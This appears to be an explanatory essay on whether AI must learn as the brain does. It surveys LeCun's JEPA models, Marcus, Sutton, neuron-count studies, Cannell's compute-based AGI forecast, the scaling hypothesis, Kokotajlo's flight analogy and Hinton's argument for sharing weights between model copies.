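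His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. During training, the developers hid parts of each video. One network, the encoder E, turned the visible parts x into a representation, which is a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor P, used this to predict the representation of the hidden parts y. Training reduced the error

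loss = |P(E(x)) − E′(y)|,

where E′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. If the hidden part's representation were (0.2, −1.0, 0.7) and the prediction were (0.1, −0.8, 0.7), the errors would add up to 0.3. The encoder can leave the leaves out of its representation, so the predictor never has to guess how they move.

This freedom creates a problem, because the encoder could turn every video into (0, 0, 0), and the predictions would then always be right even though the model had learned nothing. The slowly changing copy helps prevent this, because training adjusts the prediction to match the copy without changing the copy to make the prediction easier.

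To control a robot, the developers trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, together with the arms' movements, so that it learned how each movement would change the representation. They gave the robot a picture of the desired result. Before each movement, the system predicted the effects of many possible actions and chose the one that brought the predicted representation closest to that of the picture. In two laboratories whose robots had supplied no training data, V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and a box in 65 per cent. Octo, a system that learned by imitating robot demonstrations, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent. V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a model that predicted video took about four minutes and never completed the task.

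These are good results for so little robot data, but the tasks were short. For picking up and placing objects, the researchers gave the system pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the result, whereas a toddler can work out the steps alone. The system also paused for 16 seconds between movements, which a toddler doesn't do, and it was sensitive to the camera's position.

JEPA models also offer evidence about whether intuitive physics has to be innate. In 2025, Garrido and colleagues, a Meta group that included LeCun, showed an earlier version pairs of possible and impossible events, as psychologists do with infants. The model's prediction errors were usually larger for the impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Models that predicted pixels did little better than chance. A JEPA model trained on only a week of video still beat chance, so some knowledge of objects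 can come from general learning. But on a harder test that Meta published a few months later, most models performed at chance, while people were nearly perfect.

### LeCun's company in 2026

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to develop world models. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, investors initially put in $1.03 billion and valued the company at $3.5 billion, though it had no product or research results of its own. The company plans to work mainly with industry. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists manufacturing, robotics and biomedicine among its intended customers, but gives no date for a first model.

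The published results so far are research papers, and they show a gain in efficiency but not yet a new ability. VL-JEPA, which LeCun and some of his future staff released in December 2025, handles both images and language. LeMagIT reports that it matched the best slightly larger models at understanding images and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, the steps that turn its representations into text.

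In May 2026, LeCun, David Klindt and Randall Balestriero published a proof about LeJEPA, a version of JEPA that prevents the encoder from giving every input the same representation by spreading the representations out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), they showed that under certain conditions LeJEPA recovers the real variables behind its inputs, such as an object's position and speed. Plans made with the model would then be as good as plans made with the true variables. But within the class of worlds they studied, the guarantee holds only if those variables have a Gaussian distribution. The data must also cover the possible situations fairly evenly.

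They tested this on a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the training images covered the arm's positions evenly, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the images came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. This complicates the comparison with children, who also spend much of their time pursuing goals. In a second paper that month, the group tested current world models and found them brittle.

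LeCun has not softened his view of LLMs. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he called them a dead end at the RAISE summit in July. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, describes another study, which LeCun and Balestriero released on 29 October. They claim that a small model with suitable training data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. If other researchers confirm this, it will be a reason to think that size cannot make up for the wrong training. But LeCun's forecast also requires the small model to reason or plan better than the LLM, which this result would not show.

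### Symbols and rules

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he described a network that learned to copy binary numbers but was trained only on even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it tended to answer 1110. A person would probably guess the rule was to repeat the number. This rule contains a variable, which can stand for any number, including one the learner has never seen.

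In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus proposed a hybrid in which neural networks would handle perception and learning from examples, while a symbolic system would store facts, apply rules and keep track of individual people and objects. He also wanted the hybrid to start with some knowledge of space, time and causes.

Mathematics provides evidence on both sides. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which combined neural networks with formal systems for checking or deriving proofs. A year later, one of its LLMs reached gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language, without any formal system. LLMs can also copy strings they have never seen, so they can now handle Marcus's original example. Marcus counters that many LLMs now solve problems by writing and running computer code, which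 is made of symbols and rules. That supports his claim that symbols are useful, but the models learned to use these tools through ordinary training, without anyone having to build the rules into the networks.

### Additions or a replacement

Most of Marblestone's ideas would add to present systems. Developers could give a network more cost functions, or introduce them in stages. He also suggests training an image-recognition network to predict the brain activity of people looking at the same pictures, so that it might learn to represent the pictures as people do. This would need far more brain recordings than anyone has.

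Marblestone suspects that the cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas LLMs learn mainly to predict the next token. When Patel asked whether developers could train networks to fill in all kinds of gaps, Marblestone replied that this might be the way. He makes no strong claim that LLMs cannot reach general intelligence.

LeCun accepts that LLMs are useful for writing code, but he says "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", in a remark that The News International repeats from Wired. He wants a system that is built around a world model and chooses its actions by planning. His 2022 design also contains a fixed "intrinsic cost" that plays a similar role to Marblestone's innate rewards. He and Marblestone disagree less about which parts an intelligent system needs than about whether an LLM can be one of the main ones.

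LeCun's replacement would still keep neural networks and backpropagation, but change what the network predicts, the data it learns from and how it chooses actions. Marblestone thinks the cortex may use a rough form of backpropagation. If either is right, AI could have the brain's learning rule and still lack something important.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers spent years giving chess programs human ideas about strategy, but in 1997 a computer beat the world champion mainly by searching through huge numbers of moves. Go followed a similar course about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that built-in knowledge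 helps at first but later holds a system back, and that two general methods, search and learning, do better because they can use ever more computing power.

This argument counts most against Marcus, who wants engineers to supply some of the knowledge. He has replied that the programs that mastered Go were hybrids of neural networks and a hand-designed search through a tree of moves. Sutton can accept this example because he regards search as a general method. The argument counts less against LeCun, because JEPA learns its representations from data and can use more video as computers improve.

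Zador could answer that evolution is itself a general method, one that produced brains full of innate structure through an enormous amount of trial and error. He suggests that AI researchers also search for better wiring, which they could do with computers instead of designing it by hand. He cites convolutional networks, which detect the same features everywhere in an image because moving a cat to another corner doesn't change what it is. Engineers built in that assumption, drawing partly on studies of the visual cortex, and it greatly improved computer vision.

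A later result supports Sutton, but it also helps explain why brains have innate structure. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested the Vision Transformer, a network with fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks have. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million. Built-in structure was most valuable when data were scarce, as they are for a young animal. An AI developer with enough data may be able to do without it, though this is harder in robotics, where collecting data takes time and equipment.

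Sutton criticises LLMs, although people often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* in their defence. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, have no real goal, and do not learn from the results of their actions during use. They use vast amounts of computation but also depend on human knowledge in the form of text. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. He rejects built-in human knowledge, but like Zador, he thinks researchers should start with animals. He said that understanding a squirrel would take them most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

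## The view that the human brain is an ordinary learning machine at large scale

Sutton believes that a squirrel's brain contains most of what intelligence requires. If so, people may be cleverer than squirrels mainly because they have larger brains and train them for longer. Jacob Cannell thinks this is the main reason, and he expects AI to reach human ability in much the same way. The best biological evidence for this view comes from *The Human Brain in Numbers*, by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009).

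### Counting neurons

An elephant's brain is about three times as large as a person's, and a cow's is four or five times as large as a macaque's. Brain size alone is therefore a poor guide to intelligence. Many researchers instead compared brain size with body size, and found that the human brain is seven or eight times as large as that of a typical mammal of the same weight. But capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas on this measure, although gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

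Herculano-Houzel counted neurons instead. She described her laboratory's method in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser (2014), *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*. The researchers turn a preserved brain into soup with detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Each brain cell has exactly one nucleus. They stain the nuclei, mix the soup evenly and count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, using a second stain to identify those that came from neurons. If a millionth of the soup contained 86,000 neuronal nuclei, the brain would have had 86 billion neurons. Processing a human brain takes about a month. The method destroys all information about how the neurons were connected.

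The counts showed that brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. In rodents, brain mass grows roughly as N^1.55, where N is the number of neurons, so a brain with ten times the neurons weighs about 35 times as much. In primates the exponent is about 1.06, so a brain with ten times the neurons weighs only 11 times as much. A capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75-gram brain, while a capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in a 52-gram brain. A rodent would need a 35-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a person.

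Herculano-Houzel then used the rule for other primates to predict the number of neurons in the human brain. The rule gives 93 billion for a primate brain weighing 1.5 kilograms, and her laboratory counted an average of 86 billion in humans. She concluded that the human brain is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". Gorillas and orangutans have about a third as many neurons as humans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

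The elephant was a good test of whether neuron counts could explain intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex had about a third as many neurons as a person's. Herculano-Houzel suspects that the huge cerebellum helps control the trunk, and that the number of neurons in the cortex, not the whole brain, limits intelligence.

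The long-finned pilot whale is harder to explain, because it has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a human has. Cannell replies that these whales grow up faster than people and have little chance to use tools in the open ocean. This may be right, but it means that the number of cortical neurons is not enough to explain human achievements.

The human brain also fits the primate rule less closely than the total neuron count suggests. The rule predicts 25 billion neurons in the cortex, but people have about 16 billion, and even that figure is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each, some people had at least twice as many as others. But none of these figures is evidence that people have far more cortical neurons than expected for a primate with such a large brain.

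### What a count leaves out

One critic compared the argument from neuron counts to examining a brain with instruments that detect only the number of neurons and the energy they use, then concluding that the brain is remarkable only for its size. Herculano-Houzel, however, thinks changes in particular brain areas may contribute to human intelligence along with the large number of neurons.

The prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and self-control, is the usual candidate for a region that sets the human brain apart. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old estimate that it makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human cortex, against 17 per cent in chimpanzees. But in 2016 Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that the region contained about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates (reported by Neuroscience News in *Total Number of Neurons,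 Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, 2016). The old estimate is a share of the cortex and the 2016 figure is a share of its neurons. Researchers also disagree about where the prefrontal cortex begins.

Genetic evidence points to changes in both the number of neurons and their wiring. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes that extra copies of one stretch of DNA gave monkeys, apes and especially people more neurons, which would be a change of scale. But SRGAP2C, a gene only humans have, affects connections. When Schmidt and colleagues at Columbia University gave it to mice in 2021, neurons in the mice's cortex received more connections from other cortical neurons, and the mice became better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers.

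Human cells can also affect how fast an animal learns. Mice and primates share almost all their cell types, according to *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, but cells of the same type may work differently. In 2013 Han and colleagues put human glial cells, which support neurons, into the brains of young mice. The human cells largely replaced the mouse ones, and the mice learned several tasks faster. Cannell admitted that he would not have predicted this, and suggested that the human cells sped up learning but used more energy.

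People also take longer to mature. In 2012 Philipp Khaitovich and colleagues reported that the activity of genes involved in building synapses in the prefrontal cortex peaks at about age five in humans, but in the first year in chimpanzees and macaques. This slower development gives children much longer to learn while their brains are still easy to change.

So the human brain is more than a monkey brain with extra neurons, but most of the known differences look like changes to settings: how many cells to grow, how densely to connect them and how long to keep them adaptable. The mouse experiments suggest that the basic machinery is the same, since a mouse brain could use the human parts. This supports Cannell's case against a uniquely human algorithm, but it doesn't show whether mice and people share an algorithm that AI lacks.

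### Cannell's universal learning machine

Cannell first made his case in a 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He argued against the theory, popular in evolutionary psychology, that the mind is a collection of specialized programs that evolved for tasks such as recognizing faces or choosing mates. Cannell thinks the genome supplies only a general learning system, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a small set of simple circuits. In his view, the brain learns everything else that matters, including language and logic.

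Besides the rewired ferrets, he cites blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. Brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in the visual cortex.

The location of an ability in the brain does not tell us whether it is innate. One reader objected to the view that the brain is an ordinary learning machine because the same abilities appear in the same places in nearly everyone's brain, and because damage to one small region can leave a person permanently unable to recognize faces. Both facts seem to suggest inherited programs, but reading also depends on roughly the same region in everyone who can read, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. Similar wiring and similar experience can therefore lead different brains to put a learned skill in the same place.

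Byrnes agrees with most of this, but Cannell thinks deep learning already uses the same broad kind of algorithms as the cortex. He thinks evolution found a suitable design long ago, perhaps several times. His essay *Brain Efficiency* notes that very large brains evolved separately in primates, whales and elephants. Birds are perhaps a better example, because they have no layered cortex like ours. *Neurons And Intelligence* reports that birds have up to 200,000 neurons per milligram of brain, compared with about 25,000 in people, so a small crow can have as many neurons as a fairly large monkey. Some crows make tools, and if two quite different brain layouts can support such behaviour, the details of the mammalian cortex may matter less than Byrnes thinks.

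Cannell still has to explain why only people build rockets. He estimates that a human brain gets about ten times as much training as a chimpanzee's, mostly because it is three times as large and its higher areas learn for about twice as long. He thinks this was enough for language, which lets a person inherit a compressed record of what earlier people discovered, whereas a chimpanzee learns mainly from its own life. On his account, a person raised by animals would be just a smart animal. Cannell compares the build-up of knowledge to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a small increase in material can start a reaction that then grows by itself.

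### Computation multiplied by time

In 2022 Cannell turned this view into a formula:

P = C × T,

where C is the number of operations a brain or network performs per second, T is how many seconds it spends learning, and P is the total computation of its training. He claimed that P predicts the rough order of intelligence among both animals and AI systems, provided that their architectures and learning algorithms are flexible and efficient enough.

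For a brain, Cannell usually multiplies the number of synapses by 100 operations per second, then by the time the animal takes to mature. A person has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and learns for about 10⁹ seconds, or 30 years, which gives 2 × 10²⁵ operations. He rounds this to 10²⁵. The rate of 100 operations per second is debatable, because he thinks synapses are active only about once a second on average.

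In one comparison, Cannell compares an owl monkey's vision with that of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. For the monkey, he divides the human figure by 100 because its brain has about 1 per cent of the capacity of a human brain, by 10 because it matures ten times faster, and by 10 again because its visual cortex is about a tenth of its brain. The result is 10²¹ operations, and CLIP also used about that many. He judges CLIP's vision to be somewhere between an owl monkey's and a person's, roughly as the formula predicts. But CLIP mainly matches pictures to descriptions, and he estimates that this kind of recognition occupies only about a tenth of the neurons an animal uses for vision.

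Cannell's comparison between a cat and a program that plays Minecraft is less convincing. A cat has about 1.2 × 10¹² synapses and matures in 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about eight months, so its P is about 2 × 10²¹. VPT, an OpenAI program that learned Minecraft from 70,000 hours of video and then from rewards, had a P of 5 × 10²², about 20 times as high. It could craft diamond tools, which takes a long series of steps. Cannell ranked it between a cat and a raven.

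Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who helped run a Minecraft competition, rated VPT well below a cat. He pointed out that a simulated world is much less varied than the real one, and that VPT might have memorized common human strategies. Cannell withdrew his original claim that VPT played as well as expert humans. He still thought a similar program could do well in a realistic cat simulator, but agreed that a cat's brain is more general and uses computation more efficiently.

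The formula's main weakness is that there is no common test for deciding whether a cat is cleverer than a program that plays Minecraft. Small brains are also a problem for the formula. The neuroscientist Beren Millidge observes in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) that even animals with tiny brains can behave flexibly in a complex and uncertain world. By Cannell's count, a honeybee's brain uses less computation than AlexNet, a 2012 network that could only label pictures.

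Cannell's own list also shows that a large amount of computation does not guarantee learning. He estimates that the computers that once secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, thousands of times more than a human brain performs in 30 years, and they learned nothing. The formula works only among systems that learn about equally well. Byrnes denies that LLMs learn as well as brains, so using the formula to compare the two assumes what he disputes.

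### How Cannell reached 75 per cent by 2032

To estimate when training runs would reach the human level, Cannell extended the trend in the computation used for the largest ones, allowing for slower progress in chips. The trend reached the level of a honeybee between 2012 and 2016 and that of a raven between 2016 and 2024. It would reach the human level between 2026 and 2032. He calculated that fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's new H100 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year, at a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. Many research groups could then afford experiments on the scale of a human brain.

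He considered what might stop this, including a sudden end to improvements in chips, a special human architecture, or a preference among companies for narrow AI. He thought these were all unlikely and gave a 75 per cent chance of AGI by 2032. He based the figure partly on the trend and partly on his judgement about these risks.

Developers reached 10²⁵ operations sooner than Cannell expected. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Cannell thought GPT-4 was at least as capable as the brain's language areas on their own, but weak at planning and creativity because it lacked components that all intelligent brains have. So a human amount of computation was not enough by itself. This doesn't refute his forecast, since he treated 10²⁵ as uncertain by about a factor of ten and expected the chance of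 success to keep rising with more computation.

He also accepts that AI software lags behind the brain's, so he did not claim that developers could simply enlarge the models of 2022. He expected hardware to catch up first, and he thinks the brain uses something like backpropagation but better. He expects the software gap to close quickly because cheaper computation would help AI researchers find better algorithms. They have plenty of ideas but can't afford to test most of them at full scale. He compares them to programmers who have to wait months to run each new version of their program.

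Cannell and Byrnes therefore disagree less than the phrase "brain exceptionalism" suggests. Both think the brain learns better than current AI. If its algorithm is only 100 times as efficient, developers could make up the difference with 100 times the computation. But if LLMs can't learn certain things at any scale, as Byrnes believes, more computation will not help until someone finds the missing algorithm.

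### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made a related argument in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that keeps improving with size, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they train larger networks on more data. In a weaker form, more computation mainly helps researchers search for the brain's methods, which they still have to invent one by one. Cannell's view falls somewhere between the two because it includes a software gap.

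Branwen was responding to GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 but almost the same architecture. After seeing a few examples in its input, GPT-3 could do many tasks that OpenAI had not specifically trained it to do. Earlier that year, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that an LLM's loss fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the total training computation. Ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and a million times cut it by half.

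Branwen argued that the last of these gains are the most valuable, even though they sound small. A model can reduce its loss a lot by learning which words are common, and then by learning grammar. After that, it can improve only on words that depend on the meaning of the text, such as the answer at the end of a calculation. To predict those words reliably, it has to learn something like reasoning.

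The hypothesis predicted the next few years of progress better than most of its critics did. It is harder to use it to forecast a particular ability, because a curve of average loss doesn't show when a model will learn to plan a long project. Evidence from later models is also less clear than the evidence from GPT-3. Developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning and improved their training data, so they can't attribute all the gains to size.

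### Has machine learning already found what the cortex does?

Millidge has written that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". He partly explains why in *Thoughts on future of PC* (2023), where PC stands for predictive coding, a theory of how the brain learns. He thinks the cortex is highly uniform, starts without knowledge and probably learns by predicting its next sensory input. LLMs learn from text in a similar way, and this kind of learning works well at large scale.

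Ohmae and Ohmae (2025) argue that the cortex and the cerebellum both build world models by predicting events and learning from their errors, as AI models do. *The neuroscience of transformers* (2026) tries to match the parts of a transformer, the architecture behind most LLMs, to circuits in the brain. In Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025), a researcher explains that activity inside language models partly matches activity in the brain's language system.

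But two systems can share a goal and still learn by different algorithms, just as two students can prepare for the same exam with different methods and one may need far fewer books. Millidge himself spent years trying to understand how the cortex determines which connections to change after an error, and he calls this perhaps the most fundamental challenge in computational neuroscience. His claim is plausible for what the cortex predicts but much less secure for how it learns to do so, which Byrnes thinks is the secret.

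### Different architectures with similar results

The critic who cited Millidge also argued that most progress in AI comes from scale, and that architecture matters little once it is good enough. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of 1,000 tokens involves about half a million comparisons. Mamba and RWKV, two newer architectures, instead keep a running summary of fixed size and update it with each token. Yet they perform about as well as transformers of similar size on many language tasks.

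Another commenter replied that the models might all perform alike because they share a limitation. Developers train them all with backpropagation to predict the next token in similar text. If this kind of training can't produce some human ability, changing the architecture won't reveal that.

The equivalence is also only approximate. In 2024 Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers were much better at copying long strings than models that store their input in a fixed-size summary, which can hold a limited amount of information. Kaplan and colleagues found that the LSTM, an older architecture, did worse than transformers on long passages. Researchers also have little reason to publicize the many designs that do worse than a transformer, so the well-known alternatives are a biased sample.

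The results are therefore decent evidence against the idea that intelligence depends on one particular architecture. They provide almost no evidence about the learning rule, because all these models use the same one. A better test would change the rule or the training objective but keep the data and the amount of computation the same. LeCun's JEPA models already use a different objective. The cortex's learning rule can't be tested this way until neuroscientists know what it is.

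## The view that AI need not learn as the brain does

Neuroscientists may not know the cortex's learning rule for a long time. Some people think AI developers don't need it, because AI can become as capable as people while learning in another way. Others add that if AI turns out to need a missing algorithm, AI systems will soon be able to find it.

### Birds and planes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo imagines an argument between two characters, Shorty and Longs. Shorty expects human-level AI within a few years of the first neural network as large as the brain and trained for as long as a human lifetime. Longs replies that the brain differs from artificial networks in that it probably doesn't use backpropagation, its supporting cells may take part in the computation, and it can reassign work after an injury.

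Kokotajlo then moves the argument to the late 1800s. Shorty now expects a flying machine soon after engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Longs replies that birds flap their wings, that nobody has modelled how air moves between their feathers, and that feathers grow back. People built planes even though all of this was true.

Kokotajlo concludes that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI is hard to build, because evolution would have made the brain complicated in any case. A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy and might not fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times as long would give predators more chances to kill the child. Natural selection would therefore have favored instincts and specialized circuits that reduced the need for neurons and experience, and these had millions of generations to evolve. Some of the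 brain's complexity may keep animals interested in survival and reproduction without making them any smarter.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a simple but very large network would be enough for human-level AI. Suppose also that a brain as complicated as ours had a 95 per cent chance of evolving if such a network is enough, and a 99 per cent chance if it is not. The brain's complexity should then lower their estimate only from 50 to 49 per cent.

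He also thinks extra computing power makes the design problem easier. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have worked even with an engine 100 times as powerful, but someone with such an engine could have found a crude design that flew. Similarly, a design for an intelligent network might be easier to find if it doesn't have to be efficient.

Anyone who cites a special property of the brain as a reason to expect slow progress therefore has to show that AI needs the property and that developers won't work out how to supply it soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo tries to make this case for the brain's ability to learn from little data. An AI that managed a company might need so much experience that its skills were out of date by the time it had learned them, or it might make too many expensive mistakes while learning. Researchers have also tried for decades to make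 AI learn from less data. He calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it yet, because he suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that planes would need the energy efficiency of birds, or that nobody would learn to steer them for decades.

### What counts as flying?

Kokotajlo guessed that engine power had determined when people learned to fly, then had an assistant collect data on early engines. The data fitted his guess. Engines improved steadily, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903 with one that produced roughly as much power for its weight as bird muscle. He thinks engines determined the decade of the first flight, although who made it depended on insight and experiment.

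Samuel Langley, a rival of the Wrights, had an engine more than four times as powerful as theirs and only slightly heavier, but his aircraft crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. So a good engine was not enough. Still, the two teams were ready to try within weeks of each other, which is what Kokotajlo would expect if both had been waiting for better engines.

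The Wrights also understood the principles of flight they needed before they had an engine. According to *Brains planes blimps and algorithms*, an essay that argues for taking the comparison with birds seriously, they spent a lot of time studying birds, helped develop simple models of lift, tested those models in wind tunnels and built new types of gliders. By 1902 they had a glider they could steer. The date of powered flight could depend on engines only because people already understood much of the rest.

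People disagree about whether AI has reached that stage. If neural networks trained by backpropagation are like the Wrights' glider, they may mostly need more computing power, as the glider needed an engine. Byrnes could instead compare LLMs to balloons, which carried people more than a century before planes did. Balloons were useful and kept improving, but adding an engine would not have turned one into a plane.

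The comparison with flight also leaves unclear what would count as success for AI. Anyone could see whether a machine had left the ground, but general intelligence has no equally obvious test. LLMs already succeed if the test is doing valuable intellectual work, but they may not if it is learning to run an unfamiliar business without help. Kokotajlo's target is "transformative AI", which could include a powerful set of research tools that lacked some human abilities. He could therefore be right about that target even if Byrnes is right that LLMs will never match people at everything.

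Kokotajlo himself calls the history of flight weak evidence. He would like to see a study of other inventions with counterparts in nature, since flight may not be typical. He also left "size" and "training time" undefined, which makes Shorty's forecast hard to check. For example, GPT-4 reached the human level of total computation by Cannell's estimate, but it probably had far fewer connections than the brain.

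### Hinton's case for the machine's method

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped make backpropagation popular, thinks AI may already learn better than the brain. According to *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023), he reasoned that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the technology behind ChatGPT had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He suggested that GPT-4 might have a "much better learning algorithm". In an interview with Scott Pelley, which Digital Scholarship quotes, he described this as a better way of getting knowledge into the connections.

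Hinton's figures are rough. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he said such models know a thousand times as much as a person. If a model has a hundredth as many connections as a brain, it would hold 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. But nobody has measured how much a person knows, and the comparison seems to cover mainly the kind of knowledge found in text. A person's synapses also store how to walk, catch a ball and recognize a friend's voice.

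Even if the figures are right, they show only that backpropagation is good at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections. The brain, by contrast, has about 100,000 synapses for every second of experience, so it has plenty of room for knowledge but little material to learn from. Its learning rule could be worse than backpropagation at storing knowledge compactly but much better at learning from a few examples, which is the ability Byrnes's claim is about.

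Hinton argues that a trained model learns new things quickly, much as a physicist understands a new experiment faster than a schoolchild does. On this view, it is unfair to compare an untrained network with a person who already knows a great deal. But a released model normally learns new things in context, which leaves its weights unchanged, whereas the physicist can remember the experiment for years.

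### Sharing what each copy learns

Hinton's other argument doesn't require a better learning rule. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) contrasts digital computers with brains and other analog hardware, which computes using the physical quirks of its own parts. Analog hardware can run on very little power, but what it has learned is lost when the hardware dies. A digital model can run on any suitable computer, so developers can make thousands of identical copies, train each on different data, and then average the changes to their weights.

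Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies of a model. Training on different data would raise it by 0.04 in the first copy and lower it by 0.01 in the second. The average change is an increase of 0.015, so the weight becomes 0.515 in both copies, and each copy has learned from data that only the other processed. Developers already train large models in roughly this way. People can't pool what they learn like this, because no two brains have the same wiring and a change to a synapse in one brain has no exact counterpart in another. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". A teacher has to put knowledge into words or actions, and the student has to work out what to change.

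In *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a writer for the Korean news site OhmyNews argues that Hinton gives the public the wrong impression. Today's LLMs do not update their weights as they talk to users, though stored conversations can make it seem so. The writer also asks what would happen if one copy's experience called for raising a weight and another's called for lowering it.

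The first objection is right about most current products, but it is less of a problem for Hinton's broader argument, since developers can collect data from use and train the next version on it. The second objection is weaker because copies routinely produce different weight changes during ordinary training, and averaging still works when they start from the same weights and combine their changes often. Averaging is less reliable if the copies have trained separately for a long time.

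AI could overtake people even with a worse learning algorithm, because copies of a model can share what they learn. If a model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person, 1,000 copies can do that practice in the time the person takes. This works well for computer programming, where practice costs little, but much less well for starting companies, where every attempt is slow and expensive.

Digital computers in general, not just LLMs, have the advantage that a system can be copied and what the copies learn can be merged. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes lists this among the ways a brain-like AI could surpass people. If he is right, a digital version of the cortex's algorithm would have the cortex's strengths as well as this advantage of digital computers.

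### Could AI find the missing algorithm?

Even if AI does need an algorithm that nobody has found, finding it might not take long if AI systems can do the research. In 2025 OpenAI set itself the goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Automating only part of the research would give a limited speedup. If an AI did a quarter of a company's research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 1.33 times as fast. Doubling the speed this way would require the AI to do half of the work. The real effect could be larger if the AI also helped with the work that people led, or smaller if experiments had to wait for computers.

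Dwarkesh Patel raises another doubt in his introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, a debate about whether human-level AIs would quickly build superintelligence. He says he has long expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to hold AI back, and he suspects that expert data accounts for most of today's progress. If so, automated researchers will improve LLMs slowly unless they can replace the experts. An algorithm that needed less data would remove this obstacle, but the researchers would have to find it first.

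Byrnes expects LLMs to help with the search as much as the software library PyTorch or a search engine does, but not to become researchers themselves. In a poll of his followers on X, most rated LLMs a bigger help to programmers than the editing software they work in, though a substantial minority disagreed. Byrnes's main claim is that LLMs won't invent a new paradigm, a family of AI methods with a different basic way of learning. That could be true even if LLMs become far more useful to researchers than a search engine, for example by speeding up thousands of improvements to LLMs.

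He also doubts that it would matter much if LLMs did make the discovery, because he is worried about the AI that comes afterwards, which would be just as dangerous whether LLMs or people invented it. But it matters a great deal for forecasting AGI, because thousands of automated researchers might find in a few years what people would need decades to find.

AI agents' chances of finding the missing algorithm depend partly on whether early versions of it are any good. Agents can run many experiments and keep whatever scores best, which works if a partial version does slightly better than its rivals at something. If the algorithm looks useless until it is almost complete, as Byrnes expects, the scores would give the agents little guidance, and they would have to understand the problem well enough to keep going without it.

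### Does a new paradigm start weak?

Greenblatt argues that early versions would be useful, partly because developers could combine imitation of humans with almost any new paradigm. They could adapt a brain-like algorithm to learn from the best human data, using perhaps 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The result should be useful well before the algorithm could reach the same level without imitation.

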